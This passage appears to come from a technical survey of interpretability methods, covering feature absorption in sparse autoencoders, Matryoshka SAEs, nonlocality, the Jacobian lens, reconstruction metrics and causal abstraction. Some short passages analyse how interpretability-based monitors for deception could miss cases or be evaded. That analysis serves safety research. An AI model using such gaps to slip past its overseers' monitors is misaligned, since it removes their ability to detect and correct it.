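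The loss function explains why this happens. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "snake" is u (leaving aside whatever else the word involves), and the activation for "short" is u + v. An SAE can represent the two words in either of these ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | u and v | u and (u + v)/√2 |
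| "snake" | "S" latent = 1 | "S" latent = 1 |
| "short" | "S" latent = 1, "short" latent = 1 | "short" latent = √2 |
| Total activity for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstruct the words perfectly, but absorption needs one active latent for "short" instead of two, so the penalty is lower. This works because "short" always starts with S. If v sometimes occurred without u, the absorbed directions could not represent it, because latents can't take negative values.

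The encoder must then turn the "S" latent off for "short". It can do this by taking the dot product of its input with u − v, which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues found this pattern when they changed their toy data so that one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one. The common feature's latent still had the correct decoder direction, but it was active only when the rare feature was absent. They suggest that this mismatch between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption.

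They also checked that the "short" latent carried the information about S. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of that for latent 6510, but it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other S words. The two therefore contributed similar amounts along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that matched the probe.

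To estimate how common absorption is, researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. If a letter has ten such correctly classified words and absorption occurs in three of them, the absorption rate is 30%, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates. Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher for larger and sparser dictionaries.

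This is probably an underestimate, because the measure doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent is only weakened. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes such partial absorption as common. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the text.

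Absorption matters for coarse features because the cases a latent misses don't form a natural subcategory of the concept. A latent for words starting with S could cover 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, depending on which words have their own latents. Researchers label a latent using the examples that activate it most. These can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, so the label "starts with S" looks correct.

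A monitor built on a general "deception" latent could have the same weakness. If a common kind of deception had its own latent, the general one might stay inactive whenever that kind occurred. Adding the specific latents to the monitor would help only if someone had found them all. Enlarging the dictionary could worsen the problem by adding specific latents that can absorb cases from the general one.

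It is unclear how often this happens to features like deception. First letters are convenient to study because the right answer is always known and a given word always implies the same first letter. Concepts such as flattery and deception don't always occur together, which should weaken the incentive for one latent to absorb another.

### Nested dictionaries

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to reduce absorption by making general latents useful on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the design. It orders the latents and chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, where m is the size of the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for all the sizes,

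Σ_j ‖a − â_j‖²

where â_j is the reconstruction from only the first m_j latents. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied this loss to a medical model and controlled sparsity by fixing the average number of active latents.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "S" latent but not the "short" latent. If the "S" latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of u + v, and its squared error is 2. If the latent is active, the error is 1. Absorption therefore increases reconstruction error, which it didn't do before, so training favors keeping the general latent active while later latents add the detail.

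In a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher controls how coarse the features are by choosing the sizes of the nested dictionaries, since early latents have to be broad to reconstruct much by themselves. Nesting doesn't remove the incentive for absorption between two latents that enter at the same size. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these SAEs are often among the best at isolating and removing particular concepts, and that their performance holds up as the dictionary grows, but that nesting doesn't guarantee the same important features across training runs or sparsity levels.

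### Curves and clusters

Some features can't be represented by a single direction, however coarse or fine they are. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. An SAE has to cover a circle with separate latents, each active along one arc.

Suppose a continuous feature, such as the time of day, lies on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent can be active at a time. With eight evenly spaced latents, every point is within 22.5 degrees of some latent's direction, so the squared error is at most sin²(22.5°), or about 0.15. With 16 latents, it is at most about 0.04. Each doubling cuts the largest error to about a quarter, so a bigger SAE can always reduce the error by dividing the circle into smaller arcs. The number of latents therefore depends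 on the size of the SAE rather than on how many parts the feature has.

To recover the curve, a researcher can group the latents:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of every pair of latents.
2. Link pairs whose similarity is above a cutoff, and treat each connected set as a group.
3. Rebuild the activations using only the latents in one group.
4. Apply PCA to the result and check whether the points form a curve, separate clusters or neither.

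The similarity cutoff determines how coarse the groups are. For seven latents spaced evenly around a circle, one for each day of the week, the similarity is 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two apart and −0.90 between days three apart. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore links only neighbouring days, which forms a ring. Grouping the latents this way restores relations that a list of their labels leaves out, such as Sunday coming between Saturday and Monday.

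Grouping can also undo some splits, for example by joining latents for algebra and geometry into one for mathematics. It is less likely to undo absorption. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the direction of "starts with S", so a similarity cutoff would probably leave it out. Grouping latents that are active together wouldn't help either, because absorption stops the general and specific latents from being active on the same word.

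### Do SAEs of different sizes find the same units?

Splitting and absorption show that enlarging an SAE's dictionary changes existing features as well as adding new ones. If SAEs found a network's basic units, a larger dictionary would keep the features of a smaller one and only add those it had missed. The narrower latents in the larger dictionary aren't necessarily basic either. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first instead of on activations. The second SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The last part looks like absorption, since the first letter of the name had become part of the latent for the person.

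*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues, who concluded that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Retraining the same kind of SAE can also change the result. However, the paper also cites evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues that groups of features can span the same subspace even when the individual features change. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. If these subspaces are stable, claims about groups of features should be more reproducible than claims about single features.

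The dictionary that scores best on standard tests isn't necessarily the best one to use. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests of recovered features. In He and colleagues' experiments, the larger dictionary recovered the model's performance less consistently than the smaller one when both described the output of attention layers (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens). They suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes but didn't test this.

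"Scientist" and "Einstein" can both correspond to something in the network, just as a country and a city can both be real places. Latents therefore need not be arbitrary, but an SAE doesn't determine which level of detail an interpreter should use.

### Feature nonlocality

A way to measure a latent's grain after training would help, because its label isn't a reliable guide, and neither is changing the latent and observing the output. For example, if strengthening a latent makes a model go back over its reasoning, the latent might represent uncertainty, or it might only make the word "Wait" more likely.

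Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose measuring how widely a latent draws on the preceding text. Let z be the latent's value at some token, and x_t the list of numbers that represents the token at position t when it enters the network. The influence of position t is the squared length of the derivative of z with respect to x_t. Dividing each influence by the total gives shares p_t that add up to 1, and the *feature nonlocality* is their entropy:

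H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

If all the influence comes from one token, H is 0. If it comes equally from 128 tokens, H is 7 bits. If half comes from one token and the rest is spread evenly over 64 others, H is 4 bits. Lin and colleagues average H over the 32 cases in which the latent is most active.

The measure seems to reflect something stable about a latent. It ranked 2,000 latents in Gemma-2-2B similarly on encyclopedia articles, school mathematics problems and Python code, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.92. Nonlocality rose through the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. When Lin and colleagues randomly paired context-dependent latents with token-level ones, the context-dependent latent scored higher in 73–84% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

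The link between nonlocality and abstractness is weaker. Latents with higher nonlocality were less likely to respond wrongly to related words inserted into a text (a correlation of −0.46), but slightly more likely to miss paraphrases (0.27). An abstract feature should survive a paraphrase, so the second result seems to count against the link. Depending on many tokens is also different from being abstract. A latent that tracks the number of characters in a line depends on many tokens but isn't abstract, while a latent for betrayal might depend on a single word.

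The measure may be more useful for checking labels than for choosing which latents to use for steering. Lin and colleagues applied it to latents that other researchers had used to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Most of the effective latents had low nonlocality and tracked position in the text, so they probably worked without recognising harmful requests. The evidence that the measure helps with steering is thin. Strengthening high-nonlocality latents improved one model's score on a mathematics test by 4.6 percentage points, but strengthening random latents improved it by 3.6.

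### Mapping entropy

Mapping entropy, which measures the differences in how often patterns occur that coarse-graining loses, can be applied to neurons instead of latents. Mele and colleagues fix the number of neurons to keep, which sets how coarse the description is, and search for the subset with the lowest mapping entropy. They try every subset for small layers and use a random search for larger ones.

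They tested the method on pairs of networks in which a larger "student" learns to reproduce the outputs of a small "teacher", which makes it possible to check which student neurons do the same job. When the student's neurons were exact copies of the teacher's, the method kept one copy of each teacher neuron, which meant two of ten student neurons for a two-neuron teacher and five of 25 for a five-neuron teacher.

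Because trained students differed slightly from exact copies, the smallest selection that represented all the teacher's neurons equally now had four neurons out of ten, or 15 out of 25. Mapping entropy penalizes discarding small differences between near-copies, whether or not they affect the output.

In another test, a layer of 30 neurons contained two kinds of neuron, and either kind alone could separate the two classes of input. Late in training, the method chose almost entirely one kind when it kept a few neurons and almost entirely the other when it kept ten or more. The coarser selection was therefore not part of the finer one, just as the latents of a small SAE may not reappear in a larger one.

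Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to tell 1s from 7s in randomly shifted images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they kept between three and 12 neurons, the chosen subset was often close in accuracy to the best of the random subsets.

None of the layers had more than 30 neurons, and the method may not work unchanged on much larger ones. With thousands of neurons, nearly every input would produce its own pattern of signs. All the patterns would then be equally rare, so mapping entropy would be close to zero for every subset and couldn't be used to choose between subsets.

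### Verbalisable representations

Gurnee and colleagues propose a coarse summary of a language model's state that consists of the words the model is disposed to say. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary:

1. At a given layer, calculate how a small change in the activation would change the activations in the final layer, at the same position and all later ones.
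2. Average these tables of derivatives over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts. The result is a single table, J.
3. Multiply J by the model's own output weights, which turn final-layer activations into a score for each token. Each row of the product is the direction for one token.

The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to mention a concept from the use of that concept in one text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was among the highest-scoring in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

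A vocabulary contains more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the token directions may span the whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be combined. Their *J-space* contains every sum of positive multiples of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. It is a collection of cones, one for each choice of tokens, although it is sometimes described as a small subspace. The closest points in the J-space typically account for less than 10% of the activations' variance.

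That small part has a large effect on the model's output. Researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's direction into a part inside the J-space, with 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping one concept for another along the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped along the remainder, scaled to the same size.

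The method selects directions by their effect on output tokens, so we should expect some effect on naming. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the answer that fitted the new concept 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

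The summary works much less well for routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another, such as Spanish with French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-space therefore lacks predictive sufficiency for ordinary text, because the model also uses language information outside the J-space.

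In a similar experiment, the model continued text whose lines all had about the same width. Numbers for the line length did not appear among the top tokens, and swapping their directions did not affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, the numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

The lens also misses some concepts the model may be using in deliberate reasoning. It has directions only for single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to express, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. In a test of 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 cases, or 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the swap. Number words did especially badly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other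 form. A monitor that reads only the J-space could reveal a plan the model is reasoning about and still miss harmful behavior that the model carries out automatically.

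## What does a small reconstruction error guarantee?

In the J-space experiments, a small share of the variance in a concept's direction affected the model's answers much more than the rest did, so a summary can reconstruct most of a direction and still miss the part that most affects the answers. Researchers nevertheless train most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to minimise reconstruction error and use it as one of the main scores for judging them.

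### Three measures

Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. The *mean squared error* is the average of ‖x − x̂‖². It depends on the scale of the activations, since doubling them all quadruples the error. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) removes this dependence:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always outputs the average activation scores 1. Both measures give the total reconstruction error on the kind of text tested, but not which directions contain the error or whether the model uses those directions.

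To test how well the model can use the reconstructions, researchers substitute them for the original activations and measure how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss on a token rises by one bit, the model gave that token half the probability it did with the original activations.

This measure is an average, so it can hide rare failures. It also can't detect the loss of information that the model has but doesn't need to predict the test text.

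Researchers often convert the rise in loss into a percentage called *loss recovered*, which depends on a baseline. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 bits normally and 3.2 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 13.0, the SAE recovers 98% of the difference. If the baseline is the average activation, with a loss of 5.0, the same SAE recovers 90%. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues note that published studies use both baselines, so their percentages aren't comparable.

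### Equal errors, different information

Suppose an activation consists of two independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The first shows whether a text is about law, and the second whether it is in French. One reconstruction keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, while another does the reverse. Both use one number per text and have an FVU of 50%. But a probe can detect legal texts perfectly and French not at all from the first reconstruction, and the reverse is true of the second.

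An FVU of 50% is high, but a small error can cause the same problem. If an activation has 100 independent coordinates of equal variance, dropping any one of them gives an FVU of 1%, even if it is the only coordinate a monitor needs.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a stronger version for linear probes trained by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Put n activations in the rows of a table X, and let y list the values the probe should predict. With a penalty of strength λ, the probe's predictions are K_X y, where

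K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Refitting the probe on the reconstructions X̂ changes its predictions by ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖², which Deshpande calls the distortion for target y. For every λ, he constructs two reconstructions with the same squared error, number of active latents and average distortion, but each preserves some target better than the other does. In his numerical example, both have a squared error of 0.25. The first has a distortion of 0.037 for one target and zero for the other, and the second has these values reversed.

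This proves that error and sparsity don't determine which readouts survive, but it doesn't prove that trained SAEs differ much in practice. To test that, Deshpande trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, one with the usual loss and one with an added penalty for distortion. Across three pairs, the penalty reduced distortion by 10.6–11.4% and barely changed the reconstruction error. Between 67% and 69% of random targets benefited noticeably, but some targets in every group of activations did worse. The SAEs trained with the penalty also did worse on a standard test in which the model has to work out who received something.

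The gain is modest, partly because the penalty counted all targets equally. Someone who knows which readouts matter can weight them more heavily. On artificial data, doing so reduced distortion for the chosen family of targets by 25.3% compared with an ordinary SAE, without measurably worsening reconstruction. But the test targets were new combinations of the same protected features, so it wouldn't help a monitor detect misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated.

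### One dominant direction

Squared error also counts each direction in proportion to its variance. Suppose one direction has 90% of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, but the SAE misses 30% of the variance in all the other directions. Then

FVU = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03

The researcher can report that the SAE explains 97% of the variance, although nearly a third of everything outside one direction is missing.

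Variance can be much more concentrated than this in language models, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. *Massive activations* are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation, at a few positions in the text. Early layers produce them, and they help create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention whatever the text is about. In the middle layers of ten models, a single direction contained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

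If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE makes almost no error along it, the FVU for the other directions is 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU, or ten times when w is 90%. Delisle and Tan measured both FVUs, and the formula was accurate to within 0.2%. In the most extreme case, their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported FVU.

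They call the variance outside the dominant direction "content", though some of it may be noise. Still, reconstructing it better seems to help the model. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, the error in the remaining directions fell by 0.8% to 33.9%. The increase in the model's loss caused by the reconstructions was also up to 44% smaller with the same number of active latents.

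The dominant direction also distorts judgments about which latents matter. Many combinations of latents can reconstruct it, and each training run finds a different one. For example, if the dominant direction is (1, 0), latents pointing along (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) add up to (2, 0), and so do latents pointing along (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). Removing one latent from either pair leaves an error in the second coordinate, where the two had cancelled each other.

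Researchers often rank latents by how much removing each one raises the loss, and this broken cancellation can put such latents at the top. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Excluding latents aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking fixed most of the problem without retraining, and 77.5–96% of the top 50 then had a match in another run.

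Only some published scores are misleading in this way. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2–5% higher than the total error. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total. In Qwen Scope, it was almost 99 times the total, but the difference nearly disappeared when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme sizes, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they scaled and filtered the activations.

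High variance doesn't imply a large effect on behaviour, either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An SAE trained to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### What the residual contains

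The part of an activation that an SAE misses, x − x̂, is its *residual*. Researchers also call it "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues found that the name covers several quantities:

- **Variance.** Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.
- **Influence on the output.** Anthropic also traced how information flows through an 18-layer model, using *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. About 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, passed through the residuals.
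- **Prompts without a good explanation.** For Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged that the same kind of tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which leaves three-quarters.

These figures can't be converted into one another. A small residual can account for a large share of the influence, and a prompt can be hard to explain even if the residuals are small.

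A larger dictionary reduces the residual, but perhaps not to zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted the formula

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 / m^0.317,

where m is the number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of SAE might get below it.

The residual is partly predictable from the activation. Engels and colleagues predicted it with a linear function, with an average R² per coordinate between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. They predicted its squared length more accurately, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Some predictability is unsurprising. If an SAE shrank every activation by a tenth, for example, the residual would be exactly a tenth of the activation and therefore perfectly predictable. Large dictionaries also tended to fail in the same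 contexts as small ones, which is more informative because it suggests that some contexts are hard for SAEs in general.

The residual can also contain information that the model needs for a task. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. But their account also included the residuals as separate components, and removing some of these severely disrupted the model. Anthropic's tracing method likewise reproduces the model's output exactly on a given prompt only because it adds the residuals back. An explanation that mentions only the latents can therefore be incomplete.

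### A certificate for the average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a formal test of whether a reconstruction preserves enough of a model's behaviour. They first collect every latent that is active on a calibration set, then measure three quantities on new passages. L is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only the collected latents. G is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss on a passage and its loss with the full SAE. The third, u, is the share of passages that need a latent outside the collection. With probability at least 1 − δ,

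original model's loss ≤ L + G + Δu + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N),

where N is the number of passages and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The square roots allow for sampling error. The SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability.

The bound requires the passages to be independent random samples from the same source as future text. It also requires a limit on the loss, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess, which prevents a single bad prediction from adding an unlimited amount to the loss.

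For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each and 95% confidence, the bound is

6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75 ≈ 7.9 bits.

Uniform guessing would give 16.97 bits, so the SAE passes easily. The SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B also passed, but those for early layers of Llama-3-8B did not:

| Layer | Loss with reconstructions | Average difference in loss (G) | Same most likely token | Bound with unlimited data |
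|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

The early-layer reconstructions were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors. The test may also exaggerate the difference between layers, because it kept only the 64 largest latents per token, even for SAEs designed to use another rule. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

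The standard for passing is low. At layer 30, the SAE passed even though its reconstruction changed the model's most likely next token about a third of the time. The certificate isn't needed to bound the model's loss, because measuring that loss directly gives a tighter bound of about 5.5 bits. G seems more useful than the pass mark for judging the SAE, because it measures how much the reconstruction changes the loss. Neither is much help in assessing a monitor's hardest cases, because users who try to evade a monitor won't produce random samples from the test distribution.

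### An accurate transcoder with the wrong mechanism

A reconstruction can be accurate on the test data even though it works differently from the network. This is a particular concern for transcoders, because researchers use them to explain how a layer computes its output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note published by Anthropic, gives a simple example. The network takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately:

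y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Trained on random sparse inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these two parts for each coordinate.

Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a latent that was active on p and produced p as its output, while the ordinary latents for the first three coordinates shifted to become inactive on p. The transcoder had memorised a data point that has no special role in the network. The incentive resembles the one behind feature absorption, since one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than three. Olah found that this kind of memorisation needs both a repeated data point and a penalty on activity.

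The error appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorising latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 at p, and the other latents are inactive. If x₁ rises to 1.3, the latent also rises to 1.3, so the transcoder outputs 1.3 for all three coordinates, while the network outputs 1.3, 1 and 1. A test set that contained p but no nearby inputs would not reveal this error.

This suggests comparing how the outputs change with the input, as well as the outputs themselves. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the network's, and the memorising latent disappeared, although the ordinary latents remained slightly distorted. He doesn't expect the derivatives to match perfectly in a real model, because superposition adds small effects that an interpreter may want to ignore. The note, which he asks readers to treat as preliminary, shows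 that an accurate transcoder can have the wrong mechanism, but not how often this happens in language models.

### The same reconstruction from different latents

An SAE's reconstruction can stay exactly the same while the meaning of every latent changes. Suppose an activation is a·w₁ + b·w₂, where a is the value of a "law" latent, b is the value of a "French" latent, and w₁ and w₂ are their directions. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees. The new latents have the values

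(a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2,

and the new directions are (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₂ − w₁)/√2. Multiplying each value by its direction and adding the results gives a·w₁ + b·w₂ again, so no measure of reconstruction can tell the two codes apart.

An English contract, with a = 1 and b = 0, now has the code (0.71, −0.71). A French recipe, with a = 0 and b = 1, has the code (0.71, 0.71). The first latent has the same value for both, so labelling it "law" would be wrong. A linear probe that reads both latents can still recover a and b exactly. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why adapting an SAE to a changed model can restore its reconstructions without making individual latents useful again. In Pythia-160M, probes that used all the latents regained their performance, but probes limited to the best few did not. This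 result fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the code had rotated.

In a real SAE, sparsity rules out many rotations, because an input like the contract needs one active latent in the original code and two in the rotated one. Ordinary SAE latents also can't be negative, which rules out more rotations. But if most legal texts in the training data are French, sparsity can favour a latent that mixes French and legal text, for the same reason that it favours absorption.

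Sparsity doesn't guarantee that an SAE finds the right directions, even when it has enough latents. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. SAEs with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance, but their latents closely matched only three of the known directions.

Rotating the reconstructed activations has a different effect from rotating the code. Deshpande shows that a probe refitted to the rotated activations makes the same predictions as before, because rotation preserves the angles and distances between them. But if the activations average zero, turning each by 90 degrees gives an FVU of 200%, and the rest of the model would process them incorrectly because it isn't refitted. So a large reconstruction error shows that information isn't encoded in the way the rest of the model uses, but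 the information may still be there.

A small reconstruction error doesn't show what the latents mean, so researchers also score how interpretable they are. Typically, a language model writes a description of a latent, then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the latent. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, strengthened individual latents, and had another model rate how fluent the resulting text was and how well it followed instructions and expressed the intended concept.

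The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was about 0.30, which means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs, where 50% would indicate no relationship. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and indistinguishable from zero among those with several hundred active latents per token. When Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. These correlations are calculated across whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a clearly labelled latent steers better than a poorly labelled one in the same SAE.

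## Must a coarse feature play the same causal role as the activity it summarises?

A latent can have a clear label and help to reconstruct activations even if the rest of the network does not use it. To find out what a coarse feature does, researchers have to change the activity it summarises and compare the result with what their description predicts. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this comparison. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it as a common language for many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and steering.

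### A small model of a large one

A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model with thousands of variables, and a short algorithm is one with a few. Suppose a network receives two pairs of numbers, where each number is 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and checks whether they are equal.

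*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that implements this algorithm. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are (0, 0) if the numbers match, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they don't. The variable "the first pair matches" merges the last two states, so it doesn't show which number was larger. The next layer doesn't use that information, because it gives both neurons the same weights and so responds only to their sum.

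In general, a researcher *aligns* each variable of the small model H with a separate part of the network L, and chooses a translation τ from the states of that part to values of the variable. H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if, for every input x and every change i to the aligned parts,

τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

A small model has causal fidelity to a network if changing the network and then translating the result into the small model gives the same result as translating first and then changing the small model. A coarse feature that meets this condition plays the same causal role as the activity it summarises, although it leaves out detail. Geiger and colleagues show that every constructive abstraction breaks down into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values.

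### Interchange interventions

Nobody can test every possible change to a large network, so researchers usually test changes that other inputs would produce. An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activity in the aligned part.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the activity in that part with the recorded activity.
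3. Let the network finish, and note its output.
4. Make the same swap in the small model, giving the aligned variable the value it has for the source.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which they agree. With N possible inputs, it is

accuracy = (1/N²) Σ [H's output after the swap = L's output after the swap],

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of base and source, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. For large networks, researchers use a random sample of pairs.

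A network can fail this test while answering every ordinary question correctly, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show with a tiny example. The network receives p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two neurons,

H₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and H₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ − 1 is above zero. All four answers are correct:

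| p, q | H₁ | H₂ | H₁ + H₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | false |

The small model has a variable V₁ that copies p and a variable V₂ that copies q, and its output is "true" if both are true. Align V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂. Each variable allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interchanges. The network and the small model agree on 26 of them, or 81.25%. These are the three failures for V₁, all of which should produce "true":

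| Source | Base | H₁ from source | H₂ from base | H₁ + H₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | false, true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| true, false | true, true | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| true, false | false, true | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

V₂ fails on the same three pairs with source and base swapped. Four of the six failures occur exactly at the threshold, where the network outputs "false".

The network doesn't keep p and q separate, though this wasn't evident from its correct answers. H₁ includes a small contribution from q, and H₂ includes one from p. When p and q are both true, these contributions raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05, and without them the network would answer "false". The last interchange in the table removes both contributions.

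No input puts the network in that state, so the failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the network's answers to the four inputs. But someone who plans to edit H₁ and uses the small model to predict the result will sometimes be wrong. Geiger and colleagues also used a failed interchange as a training example, and one update to the weights raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers.

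### Learning the alignment

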